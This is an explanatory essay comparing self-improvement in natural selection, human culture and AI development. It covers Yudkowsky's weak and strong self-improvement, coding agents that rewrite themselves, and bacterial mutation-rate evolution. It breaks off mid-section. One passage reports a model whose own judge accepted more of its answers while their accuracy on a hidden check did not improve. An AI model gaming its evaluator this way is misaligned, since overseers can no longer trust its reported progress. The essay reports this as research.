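# What counts as self-improvement: natural selection, human culture and AI systems compared

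## The parts of a process that improves things

Self-improvement, in the broadest sense, means that a process changes its own workings and produces better results afterwards. Today the term is used mostly in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers speak of *recursive self-improvement* when AI systems help to build better AI systems, which can then help with the next round. Older processes also produce good designs. Natural selection produced eyes and wings, and human culture (the knowledge and techniques that people learn from one another) produced boats, calculus and vaccines. Both also changed some of their own workings. Sexual reproduction changed how genes combine, and writing changed how knowledge outlives the people who hold it. Comparing the three processes requires terms that apply to all of them.

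### Rare designs in a large space

An *optimisation process* is one that reaches rare, good designs in a large space of possible designs. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a car as an example. Randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost certainly not produce a working vehicle, because very few of the possible arrangements work. Anything that repeatedly produces working cars must therefore be doing something other than choosing arrangements at random. Yudkowsky counts both natural selection and human intelligence as optimisation processes, though he grants that the description is approximate because neither has a single consistent set of preferences.

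Proteins show how large such a space can be. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, so even a short chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. One molecule of each would take up more room than the known universe, according to *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins*. *Natural protein sequences are more intrinsically disordered than random sequences* cites an estimate that nature has tried between 10²¹ and 10⁴³ proteins since life began. The size of the space matters because only a relatively small fraction of random sequences would make a functioning protein. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, a review of the origin of life, accepts this, and also accepts that the existence of functioning proteins needs an explanation.

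The rarity of a design also gives a measure of how much optimisation went into it. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposes ranking the possible outcomes and counting how many are at least as good as the one that came about. If n of N possible outcomes are at least that good, the score is log₂(N/n) bits, so a one-in-a-million design scores about 20 bits. Biologists have a similar measure called *functional information*, which ranks configurations by how well they perform some function, such as how much an enzyme speeds up a reaction. Jack Szostak and coworkers introduced it, and *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* extends it to evolving systems in general. Both measures require somebody to choose the ranking and count the alternatives, and nobody can count the alternatives to a whole animal or a scientific theory. Both also score only the design, so two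 processes that arrive at the same design get the same score, even if only one of them is getting better at searching.

Yudkowsky's account separates the optimiser from the design. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* instead defines an *optimizing system* as a physically closed system that contains both and tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it. The difference matters for self-improvement because a process that alters itself both does the improving and is part of what it improves. Separating the two still helps when comparing processes, as long as we state each time which parts count as the optimiser and which as the design.

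### The cat and the process that made it

The *object level* consists of the things that a process improves, and the *meta level* is the process that improves them. In Yudkowsky's example of a cat, the object level includes claws, whiskers and night vision, while the meta level includes mutation, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, and the fact that some cats leave more kittens than others. The meta level is much simpler than the object level. It can be summarized as "mutate, recombine, reproduce", while the anatomy of a whole cat fills textbooks.

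The parts can also change at different speeds. *De novo Mutations in Domestic Cat* (Wang, Raveendran and colleagues, 2022) reports the sequencing of eleven sets of mother, father and offspring, which showed 0.86 new mutations per hundred million letters of DNA per generation. That is about 43 new mutations per kitten, since a kitten gets one copy of the genome, about 2.5 billion letters, from each parent. The paper compares the yearly rate in these families, 2.0 to 2.5 mutations per billion letters, with a rate of 1.2 to 2.1 derived from the genetic differences between cats and tigers, whose ancestors split about 12 million years ago. The two ranges overlap slightly, and Wang and colleagues infer that the mutation process has stayed relatively unchanged. In that time, one ancestral species evolved into both house cats and tigers.

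The levels do interact, however. Tomcats pass on about three more mutations for each additional year of age. Selection can change the age at which cats breed, as it can any other trait, and that age affects how much new variation is available for selection.

The object level also depends on which process is being considered. Within a kitten's lifetime, for example, its brain improves its hunting skill through practice on mice. A process must store its results to build on them, but the cat's learning disappears when it dies, as Yudkowsky points out, so it does not accumulate.

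### Five parts

Several authors have listed what a process needs to improve things. The geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents. Lewontin thought the same logic predicts change at every level of biological organisation. Outside biology, the philosopher Karl Popper wrote of trial and error-elimination, and the psychologist Donald Campbell of "blind variation and selective retention". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used the term "generate and test" in their theory of problem solving. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* treats all of these as one scheme in which a process generates candidates, tests them and keeps the good ones.

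That scheme yields a source of variation, a test, and a store that carries results forward. It leaves out two further parts, the machinery that runs these three and the rule by which they work together. Both are also needed to work out what a process can change about itself.

| Part | Natural selection | Human culture | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Invention and copying error | Proposed changes to code, data or weights |
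| Test | Differential reproduction | Choice of whom and what to copy | Evaluations |
| Store | The genome | Memory and writing | Code repositories and weights |
| Machinery | Cells and development | Brains and institutions | Chips and training runs |
| Rule | Fitter variants make up more of the next generation | Customs of teaching, imitation and criticism | Training algorithms and research procedures |

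The store is also called the *content base*. The *improver* is the part of the process that generates and chooses changes to the store. It is natural selection in biology, a human brain in culture, and a research team with its tools in AI development.

In biology, the test is selection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* defines as differential reproduction due to differential fitness within a common environment. By this definition, lightning that kills one cat and spares another is not a test, even though it changes which cats reproduce. Selection acts on cats, which live or die, but the store holds the genes they pass on. Philosophers of biology call the gene a *replicator* and the cat an *interactor*. The encyclopedia's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an interactor as an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment, with the result that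 some replicators leave more copies than others. Similarly, AI laboratories test a running system and keep the files that produced it.

In culture, people choose whom to imitate and which practices to adopt. They copy imperfectly, so variation comes from errors as well as deliberate invention. Institutions count as machinery because so much discovery depends on the division of labour. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) remark in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm, hunt or gather to survive, whatever books he had.

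Most current AI systems are built on a neural network. Numbers called *weights* determine the network's behaviour, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The *scaffold* is the code, prompts and tools around a model that turn it into an agent, a system that can carry out a task over many steps. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) stresses that the scaffold matters a lot for programming work, because a model's ability to inspect files, edit code and run tests depends heavily on the tools available to it.

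The *evaluator* is whatever decides whether a change counts as an improvement. It may be a software test, a human judge or another model that grades the output, and it can be wrong. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden check stayed the same.

The improver in AI development is seldom a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a research system made up of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can improve recursively without any one AI rewriting itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people also decide, at least at first, which AI systems receive computing resources, and so which lines of descent continue.

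AI development also combines features of the two older processes. Genewein and colleagues compare an AI system's code and hardware designs to genes, and reusable data such as papers, proofs and software tools to culture. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, had a fixed design, so in this comparison its culture grew while its genes stayed the same. They add that AI systems, unlike humans, have rapid and fine-grained access to their own "genetic" setup.

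The list may seem too general to be useful, since it fits three such different processes. Campbell claimed that blind variation and selective retention lie behind all genuine increases in knowledge, and critics have called this true by definition. In *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko concedes that the theory can be stated as a tautology, but replies that it can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute. In *Evolution Without Variation and Selection*, Gabora and Steel describe networks that take in products, restructure them and release them, and argue that such change can be cumulative and adaptive without variation or selection. If some of culture works this way, the list's entries for variation and test describe that part only loosely.

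Even where the list fits, the same part can differ considerably between processes. Biological mutations are small and random, whereas AI developers, human or artificial, choose their changes with a goal in mind. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* therefore replaces the usual random walk over a fitness landscape with a directed walk through a tree of possible programs. A shared list of parts is useful mainly for finding such differences, and it gives no reason to expect the three processes to obey the same laws.

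### Changing, improving, and improving the ability to improve

A process that improves things can change one of its own parts without improving that part, and it can improve the part without getting better at improving things. For example, a mutation in the gene for a DNA repair enzyme changes part of the machinery of natural selection. The enzyme has improved if it now catches more copying errors, but the lineage may not adapt any faster, because fewer errors also mean less variation for selection to act on.

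*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a robot that learns to grasp. Practice can make the robot's grip more reliable without changing the procedure, written by engineers, that turns practice into skill. The review calls the improvement process φ, so in this kind of learning φₜ₊₁ = φₜ. Chen and colleagues give a more detailed classification of the changes AI systems make. A *task-local correction* affects only the current answer. A *persistent change*, for example to weights, memory or code, carries over to later tasks. A *structural change* alters the improver, and a *criterion change* alters the evaluator or the definition of success. They add that letting a system edit its improver does not necessarily make the improver more effective.

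These parts can be hard to tell apart. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), for example, a coding agent repeatedly produced modified versions of itself, and after 80 rounds its score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, had risen from 20% to 50%. When the original agent did all the editing in a comparison run, the gains tapered off quickly. The natural interpretation is that better agents made better edits, so each improvement helped produce the next.

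*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalysed the runs and found that the gain from an edit did not grow with the quality of the agent that made it. However, 49% of attempts left a working agent when agents edited themselves, against 33% when the original agent edited its descendants. The original agent's rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, while the self-editing agents' rate rose from 43% to 55%. On these figures, self-editing helped chiefly because the editor kept up with the code it had to edit. This is arguably an improvement in the ability to improve, but a more modest one than steady growth in the quality of each edit.

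No known process rewrites all five of its parts. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a successor to that program which can edit even the code that proposes its edits, but they acknowledge that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective. The boundary differs between processes. Yudkowsky distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement by whether gains in the store directly raise the improver's ability. The questions for natural selection, culture and AI development are therefore which of the five parts each process can rewrite, and whether rewriting them makes it a different kind of process.

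## Weak and strong self-improvement: the original distinction

Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) is mostly a theory of the parts that a general intelligence needs. Its last part considers what might happen once a program has some general intelligence and can work on its own design. Yudkowsky calls a program built to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself a *seed AI*. Nobody had built one, and the closest precedents were the evolution of the hominids (the primate branch that led to humans) and the growth of human knowledge. He argued that neither shows how a seed AI would develop, because both involved a different kind of feedback.

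### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows:

1. A process that improves things divides into an improver and the content base, or store, that it works on.
2. In hominid evolution and in human culture, the improver stayed roughly constant while the content base grew.
3. In a mind with access to its own code, a better content base makes a better improver.
4. Therefore the growth curves of hominid evolution and human culture do not bound the growth of such a mind, either from below in its early stages or from above in its later ones.

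In hominid evolution, new adaptations for intelligence and language made further adaptations possible and tended to strengthen selection for both. Development sped up, in Yudkowsky's account, although selection worked as before. A change in the brain also set off the growth of cultural knowledge, but that knowledge has not had time to change the brain much in return. Learning arithmetic makes algebra easier, but the brain that learns algebra is the same kind of brain that existed before arithmetic.

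Yudkowsky calls both processes *weakly self-improving*. An external improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a store whose contents reinforce one another, so each gain makes the next one easier. In a *strongly self-improving* process, gains in the store have "direct positive feedback on the intelligence of the underlying improving process". Weak self-improvement also involves feedback and can speed up for a long time, but the feedback is only among the contents of the store.

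Yudkowsky states this in words, but a simple pair of equations shows why the conclusion follows. Let K be the size of the store, A the ability of the improver, and f(K) the help that existing content gives in finding more. In the weak case A is a constant:

dK/dt = A · f(K)

If f(K) is proportional to K, the store grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on A. In the strong case the improver's ability itself depends on the store:

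dK/dt = A(K) · f(K)

A program that starts out as a poor programmer has a small A, so it may fall well short of the exponential curve that a capable, constant improver would produce. If A rises as the store grows, the program may later exceed that curve, but the equation does not require A to rise steeply. The argument removes one reason for expecting machine self-improvement to look like history. Yudkowsky has separate reasons for expecting it to be fast.

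The premise that the improver stays constant applies only to a particular period. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in an early version of the passage that the improver "did not further increase in power during the timespan considered" (*Re: Seed AI milestones*, a message to the SL4 mailing list). The brain could therefore have evolved a great deal before culture took off without contradicting the premise.

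The premise about AI holds only for a program that understands its code well enough to improve it. Yudkowsky accepted this and expected people to do most of the work for a long time.

### From programmers to program

He calls the start of the transition *self-encapsulation*. Suppose programmers write a routine that an AI uses to retrieve memories, and the AI then improves it. The routine is now partly the AI's own work. If the programmers later improve the AI's reasoning, the AI may be able to improve the routine again. A gain in general ability can therefore produce further gains in every component the AI has taken over. This second round of improvement need not lead to a third, and if the AI has taken over only a few small components, the extra gains will be small compared with what the programmers contribute.

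The feedback can also reach different depths. In Yudkowsky's theory, computational subsystems produce cognitive talents, and talents combined with acquired expertise produce skill in a particular domain. Ordinary learning already uses skill to gain more expertise, as when a good programmer picks up new programming techniques quickly. A seed AI could also use its skill to improve its talents and the subsystems beneath them, though each deeper layer requires more intelligence to improve.

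He also uses this layered picture to answer the objection that an intelligence modifying itself is circular. High-level intelligence can improve a subsystem as a piece of computation, much as it would improve any other program, without having to improve "intelligence" as a single thing.

Yudkowsky sets out several scales of development, one of which tracks how much of the improvement comes from people and how much from the AI. He mentions optimising compilers, which translate code into machine instructions and make it run faster without changing its design.

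| Stage | What the AI contributes | What drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler level | Optimisations that leave the design alone | Programmers, who gain nothing noticeable beyond an ordinary compiler |
| A few components | Improvements to a handful of parts | Programmers, whose major improvements occasionally trigger secondary ones |
| Strong programmer domination | Possibly a significant share of the work | Almost entirely the programmers' creativity |
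| Weak programmer domination | Roughly the same kinds of improvement that people make | Programmers, who are better at it or have more time |
| Rough equality | About as much as the programmers | Both |
| AI-driven development | More than the programmers | The AI |

The paper's list ends at weak programmer domination. Yudkowsky names the two further stages in the text below the list, where he remarks that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo. "Strong" and "weak" here describe how much the programmers dominate, so an AI could be strongly self-improving in his other sense of "strong" while people still drive nearly all of its progress.

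Another of his scales measures whether improvements lead to more improvements. At the bottom, an AI applies fixed routines until they find nothing more to improve. Further up, it can search for improvements, but steady gains require exponentially more computing power. Higher still, it can usually see many possible improvements, but only the programmers' changes to its intelligence open up new kinds of design. At the top, the AI's own changes sometimes do so. An AI could therefore take over much of the development work without its changes ever opening up new kinds of design.

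Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, shows that self-modification alone does not guarantee continued improvement. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which modified other heuristics, including the ones that did the modifying. Its content therefore fed directly into its improver. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, counts it among the programs that came closest to the kind of learning that AI researchers wanted, but it stalled after appearing to work well. Eurisko still fits the definition of strong self-improvement reasonably well, since that definition sets no minimum rate of growth.

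### Three grades of self-modification

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote his paper, proposed a different classification on the SL4 list in February 2002. He distinguished three grades of self-modification by imagining changes to a brain:

1. The low-level learning algorithms and ways of representing knowledge stay fixed, while the high-level ones change through learning. This is what human brains do.
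2. The brain can add new neurotransmitters, alter how its neurons conduct signals, and make other changes of that kind.
3. The brain can rebuild itself at the molecular level, and replace its neurons, synapses and supporting cells with entirely different structures.

Yudkowsky replied that the human grade seemed to correspond to weak self-improvement, which he equated with learning, and the other two to strong self-improvement. He understood altering neurons as deliberately modifying cognitive content, and rebuilding the whole brain as deliberately modifying source code.

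The mapping is imperfect. Goertzel's human grade already includes changes to high-level learning algorithms, which could easily count as part of the improver. Since Yudkowsky classed such changes as weak, he must have meant the improver to be the low-level machinery. It is also odd to call a new neurotransmitter cognitive content, because it would alter the machinery that all thought depends on.

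Szegedy (2002), in a reply on the same thread, objected that Goertzel had confused the physical substrate with the abstract structure that runs on it. Almost any reasonably complex system is a universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. A brain with fixed neurons could therefore eventually compute anything that a brain able to rebuild its neurons could, and the grades can differ only in efficiency. To demonstrate that difference, Goertzel would have to choose tasks, define a measure of efficiency and show that one grade does better. Szegedy thought this almost impossible for most systems, because it is very hard to prove that a task needs a minimum amount of time. His objection rules out a difference in what the grades can compute in principle, but efficiency still matters because a mind with limited time cannot use a design that it would need a million years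 to find.

A month later Goertzel had doubts of his own. In *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, he tried to define *substructural* self-modification, in which a system changes its own basic components (Goertzel, 2002). He compared a person who learns a new way of thinking with a person who adds a chip to their brain for fast arithmetic and algebra. The chip suddenly makes a huge number of new mental operations possible, but learning a new way of thinking also makes some possible, so the difference seemed to him "mainly one of extent". He still thought that a finite system that never changes its basic components must eventually reach a ceiling.

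Goertzel suggested describing a system as a stack of abstract machines, each running on the one below. A computer's hardware is at the bottom, followed by its operating system, a programming language, the AI program and the easily changed parts of that program. Intelligent changes lower in the stack tend to have larger effects on how the system thinks.

Novamente, the AI system Goertzel was developing, had a layer that is hard to classify as either improver or content. Atkins (2002), on the same thread, quotes the plan for its first experiments in self-modification. Novamente would rewrite its *schemas*, the high-level programs that control its thinking, but not its C++ source code. The schemas would at first run about a hundred times slower than equivalent C++ programs. The developers hoped to reduce this to ten times slower, which they considered acceptable because schemas kept the system's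 complexity manageable. Such a system changes the procedures by which it thinks, as in strong self-improvement, but a fixed program still runs them, as in weak self-improvement.

### The protected interpreter

In 2008 Yudkowsky restated his distinction with a comparison from computing. An *interpreter* is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. Programmers can rewrite that program without changing the interpreter. Yudkowsky described natural selection as a protected interpreter that runs in the background while species evolve. The brain has the same role in culture. People today know more than the first farmers did, but both have a prefrontal cortex, a temporal cortex and a cerebellum.

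He admitted exceptions. Cells, DNA and sexual recombination each changed how selection works, and he pointed out that biologists organise the history of life around such events. Writing and science changed how people think, but he considered their effect on the brain comparatively shallow. For example, the first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, could not rewrite their own brain to follow it. With these exceptions, the claim is that the improver stays constant within an epoch and that a rare change to it starts a new one. This is weaker than claiming that the improver never changes, and much depends on how rare and how large the changes were.

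A self-rewriting AI would also have a sort of protected level, at first its machine code and later the laws of physics. Yudkowsky replied that this level would do none of the optimising. The laws of physics apply equally to good and bad search procedures, whereas the human brain contributes much to the discoveries people make with it. So a process can be strongly self-improving even if part of it is fixed, as long as the fixed part does not do the improving.

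Yudkowsky also allowed for partial cases, such as a series of drugs that each raised intelligence by five IQ points, which would infringe slightly on the protected level. A reader raised a harder case, in which people change the genes that control how their brains develop. Yudkowsky answered that the returns would come relatively slowly and that this was not the kind of feedback loop he had in mind. It should qualify under his 2002 definition, since knowledge of genetics would raise the ability of the brains that produce more knowledge. His answer seems to depend on speed, which the definition does not mention.

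Another commenter objected that learning does alter the brain. Some blind people learn to find their way by echoes, and the visual cortex of blind people can come to process braille. Taxi drivers who memorise a city develop a larger hippocampus, a region involved in navigation. The commenter asked what the protected structure was if all of this could change. In reply to a similar comment, Yudkowsky explained that by constant brains he meant brains with constant *adaptation algorithms*, such as the rule by which reinforcement rewires the connections between neurons, and that the connections themselves could change.

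This makes the claim more precise but narrower. The protected part now consists of rules for learning and the biological machinery that carries them out. The connections that hold a person's skills belong to the content base. But those connections also help produce new ideas, so part of what generates and chooses changes is content that learning has altered.

### Baum's objection

Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, had already questioned whether there was any real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2006) quotes his objection at length and answers it in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*.

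Baum suggested that the top layer of an intelligent system may be simple and contain very little knowledge. In what he called a Hayek system, for example, the auctioneer chooses the highest bid but has no knowledge of what it is comparing. He thought a very intelligent top layer was implausible for much the same reason the economist Friedrich Hayek gave against planned economies. If the top layer is that simple, a fixed improver may not be much of a handicap, because a system that left its top layer alone and added better layers underneath might be just as intelligent as one that kept rewriting its top layer.

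Baum also argued that culture has changed thought itself, because language lets people pass on programs for thinking that others can improve. His examples were the axiomatic method, which derives a subject from a few stated assumptions, and recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. He suggested that theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, also has components that people developed and passed on, for instance through bedtime stories. He thought evolution had become better at evolving by finding meaningful chunks of genetic program that could combine in new ways. He compared this to improving the lower layers of an intelligent system.

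Yudkowsky replied that Hayek's argument shows at most that a top layer cannot be as intelligent as the whole system, not that it has to be simple. More importantly, an AI could apply its entire intelligence to improving itself, whichever layer did most of the work and whichever layer it improved. This is a good answer to the claim that a simple top layer would prevent an AI from improving itself. But it also means that whether a process is weak depends on how much of the improving happens in parts it cannot change, not on whether it has a fixed layer.

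Yudkowsky conceded more about culture. He estimated that evolution can store only about one bit of information in the genome per generation, so he found it plausible that much of human mental software is cultural. But he insisted that cultural instructions work like levers on a complex machine that people did not build. Advice to try to falsify one's theories, for example, may teach a person something important but has no effect on a rock. Kanzi, a bonobo, had picked up parts of what Yudkowsky called the human operating system, but would not go to college.

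These comparisons show that culture requires a brain and that the brain contributes a great deal. But Baum's point was about what changes over time. If two people have equally good brains and only one knows the axiomatic method, that person can make discoveries the other would probably miss. We cannot decide from a comparison with a bonobo whether to call this an improvement in the improver.

Yudkowsky's general idea was "The further down you reach, the more power." His most direct defence of the distinction was about hardware. Just by thinking, people cannot make their neurons run at 200 million cycles per second instead of 200, or do arithmetic without noise, or make their brains a hundred times as large. He called this argument a cheap shot, but a valid one. He then argued that the brain's *firmware*, the built-in procedures that run on its neurons, could probably be improved as much,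 because evolution had designed both the firmware and the hardware.

The hardware examples show a difference between a person and a program that can move to faster chips. But the extension to firmware is an inference from a common designer, and Yudkowsky himself presented it as a good bet. Reaching "further down" is also a matter of degree, as Goertzel suspected when he compared a new skill with a brain chip. The reply is therefore better support for a scale of self-improvement than for two separate kinds.

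Yudkowsky also withdrew some of his wording from 2002, though he still defended the overall position. He now called the growth of culture accelerating rather than "exponential", and he was not sure that hominid evolution had accelerated over the last seven million years. He thought it had crossed some critical threshold, but saw no evidence that progress towards the threshold had been speeding up. He rejected his use of "synergetically" to describe how the contents of the store interact, because the word explained no more than "magically" would. Instead of saying that a seed AI *is* a strongly self-improving process, he now said that it should be possible to build some minds that are.

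The argument against extrapolating from history still holds after these changes, but the account of weak self-improvement has less support. That account requires positive feedback within the content base, and acceleration had been the main sign of that feedback. If hominid evolution did not accelerate, it may not have been self-improving even in the weak sense. Without the word "synergetically", the account also does not describe how existing content helps to produce more, and "magically" was a fair criticism of the original.

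### A mathematician learns a new method

The premise most open to challenge is that a process divides into an improver and a content base, even though this premise seems the most harmless. Suppose a mathematician learns proof by induction. To show that a statement is true of every whole number from 1 upwards, she proves it for 1, and then proves that if it is true of one number, it is true of the next. She uses this method to prove theorems she could not prove before, and some of them help her prove others.

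If the improver is the mathematician's inherited learning rules and the neurons that carry them out, then induction is a new item in her content base. It makes further items easier to acquire, so this is weak self-improvement. But one could equally say that the improver is the mathematician herself, since she generates and chooses the proofs. In that case, learning induction has directly raised the improver's ability, and the self-improvement is strong.

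The improver could also be the whole community of mathematicians, whose members learn the method from one another. A better method of proof would then be an improvement to the community itself. Hall made a similar argument about science. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans, but he saw no apparent upper bound on what the scientific community can learn in the long run. A learner needs an *inductive bias*, a set of assumptions that lets it generalise from what it has observed. Hall wrote that individuals often have the wrong one, but a community can try many and eventually find one that suits its subject. He concluded that science and technology already improve themselves through positive feedback.

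The facts about the mathematician are the same in both descriptions. We cannot use her record of theorems to choose between them, because the growth rate in the equation above depends only on the product A(K) · f(K). If induction doubles the rate at which she proves theorems, the predicted curve is the same whether we attribute the doubling to a better improver or to more helpful content. Separating the two requires other evidence about what each part contributes.

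Following Yudkowsky's explanation of constant brains, we could define the improver as the adaptation algorithms, which learning leaves unchanged. But this makes the improver constant almost by definition, since anything that learning changes counts as content. That the protected part does most of the improving is still a substantive claim, and Yudkowsky and Baum's real disagreement was over it. Yudkowsky gave most of the credit to the adaptation algorithms, while Baum gave much more of it to programs that people had discovered and passed on.

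Whether learned methods count as part of the improver also affects the conclusion about growth curves. If they do, the history of mathematics is already a record of strong self-improvement, and one cannot dismiss it as evidence on the grounds that its improver was constant. It might still be a poor guide to AI, because a program could change parts of itself that a mathematician cannot. She cannot use the methods she learns to speed up her neurons or replace the rules by which her brain learns.

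The labels "weak" and "strong" depend on where one draws the line, even though that difference in reach does not, so a fair comparison has to draw it in the same place for people and machines. Novamente's schemas correspond roughly to the mathematician's methods, since both are procedures for thinking that run on a fixed layer underneath. If rewriting its schemas would have made Novamente strongly self-improving, then learning induction makes the mathematician strongly self-improving too.

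## How natural selection changes its own workings

Yudkowsky treats natural selection as an improver that stays roughly constant while the species it works on change. Biologists can check part of this in the laboratory, because bacteria reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch a population's mutation rate rise and fall. Frozen samples of earlier generations help them find the mutations responsible. Biologists use the concept of *evolvability* to tell whether such a change makes selection better at producing improvements.

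### What evolvability measures

*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) defines evolvability as "the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants when acted upon by the genetic system", meaning by mutation and recombination. The mutations can be random, as long as some turn out to be improvements. Two years earlier, Altenberg had defined evolvability more strictly, as a population's ability to produce variants fitter than any that yet exist.

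An adaptation, such as a thick coat in a cold climate, helps the animal that has it. Evolvability concerns the offspring the animal's genes could produce, and may not help the animal itself. Wagner and Altenberg also distinguish *variation*, the differences in a population now, from *variability*, the tendency to vary. They liken variability to solubility, which a lump of sugar has even when it is dry.

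A trait can be highly variable without being evolvable if all its changes are for the worse. In 1959 the computer scientist Friedberg tried to evolve programs by mutating their code and selecting the best. The programs varied a great deal, but the mutations effectively randomised what the programs did, and the programs did not improve. John Koza succeeded in the early 1990s by swapping whole branches of a program's structure instead of altering its code at random. Both methods used selection, so selection alone does not guarantee improvement.

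A simple formula separates the ways the workings of selection can change. If a population has N individuals, each with U new mutations, and a fraction b of those mutations are useful, the population gets N · U · b useful mutations per generation. A higher mutation rate raises U, and a change in how genes affect traits can raise b. Recombination can speed up adaptation without changing any of the three numbers, because it affects how many useful mutations survive competition with one another.

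### Mutation rates that rise and fall

The longest record of changing mutation rates comes from the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) that the biologist Richard Lenski started. Twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from one ancestor, have evolved asexually in flasks for more than 73,000 generations. In 1997 Paul Sniegowski, Philip Gerrish and Lenski reported that three of the twelve had become *mutators*, with mutation rates around a hundred times the ancestor's. Sniegowski (2017) dates the changes to about generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. By generation 50,000 there were six mutator populations, according to the LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates*.

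A mutator usually arises when a mutation breaks a gene that helps to repair DNA or protect it from damage. *Spontaneously Arising mutL Mutators in Evolving Escherichia coli Populations* (Shaver and Sniegowski, 2003) traces two of the first three mutators to the same stretch of a repair gene, *mutL*. A six-letter sequence normally occurs there three times in a row, and in both mutators the number of copies had changed. The machinery that copies DNA slips easily on repeats, so a gene that keeps the mutation rate low contains a spot that is prone to mutate. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes a later experiment in which two populations lost six letters from a repeated stretch of *mutL*. The likely mutator mutations in that experiment appeared within 59 to 99 generations.

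Broken repair also changes which mutations occur. A defect in the gene *mutT*, for example, mainly causes mutations that turn A–T pairs in DNA into C–G pairs. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) reports that each LTEE population had developed its own rates of single-letter changes, insertions and deletions, and jumps by mobile pieces of DNA.

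A mutator allele, a version of a gene that raises the mutation rate, should lose out in the short run because far more mutations are harmful than beneficial. But the harm is small, an estimated 1% of fitness in the LTEE. The LTEE ancestor had about one mutation per ten billion letters per generation in a genome of about five million letters, so roughly one cell in 2,000 carried a new mutation. At a hundred times that rate, about 95% of offspring still have none.

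New mutators also keep appearing, since damage to any of a dozen or so large genes can produce one. If they appear at rate u and have a fitness disadvantage s, their frequency settles near u/s. With u between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and s at 0.01, they make up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the population. Each of them is about a hundred times likelier than a normal cell to produce the next mutation that sweeps through the population. If mutators make up a fraction f, the probability that one of them produces it is

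100f / (100f + 1 − f)

When mutators make up 0.05% of the population, the chance that the next beneficial mutation to spread arises in one of them is about 5%. Because the bacteria do not exchange genes, the mutator allele then spreads along with the beneficial mutation, which biologists call *hitchhiking*. After 14 beneficial mutations have spread, the probability that at least one of them arose in a mutator is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or just over half. Once mutators reach 1% of the population, the next beneficial mutation to spread is as likely to arise in a mutator as in a non-mutator, and at 50% the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of a mutator. A mutator allele can therefore take over a whole population even though it slightly harms its carriers on average.

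Mutation rates often fall again as a population adapts. Fewer large improvements remain, so the steady loss of fitness from harmful mutations matters more. In *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension between adaptation and genetic load*, Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2012) followed a population from the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) in which a broken *mutT* gene had raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Two of its lineages later acquired separate mutations in another repair gene, *mutY*, that cut the rate by 40 to 60%. This reduced the fitness lost to harmful mutations from about 1% to about 0.5%. Returning to the ancestral rate would have recovered only another 0.5%, and the lineages would have lost most of their extra supply of beneficial mutations.

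Mutator mutations seldom reverse, because many mutations can break a gene but few can restore it. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* cites an estimate of about one new mutator per million bacteria per generation, and predicts that the reverse change is rarer. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, bacteria adapting to ethanol became mutators, but their mutation rates dropped quickly while the experimenters held the ethanol concentration constant. Sequencing showed no reversal of the mutator mutations, which suggests that changes elsewhere in the genome had compensated for them.

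A higher mutation rate does not always lead to faster improvement. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) evolved strains with four different mutation rates for 3,000 generations. Populations with modestly raised rates adapted faster, but some of those with the highest rates adapted less well, and their mutation rates fell sharply. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* also reports results that do not fit a general link between higher mutation rates and faster adaptation.

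Mutators also occur outside laboratory flasks. Ramiro, Durão and colleagues found *E. coli* in the mouse gut that mutated at up to 1,000 times the normal rate (*Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, 2020). Lineages with very different mutation rates coexisted there for more than 1,000 generations.

### What keeps mutation rates from reaching zero

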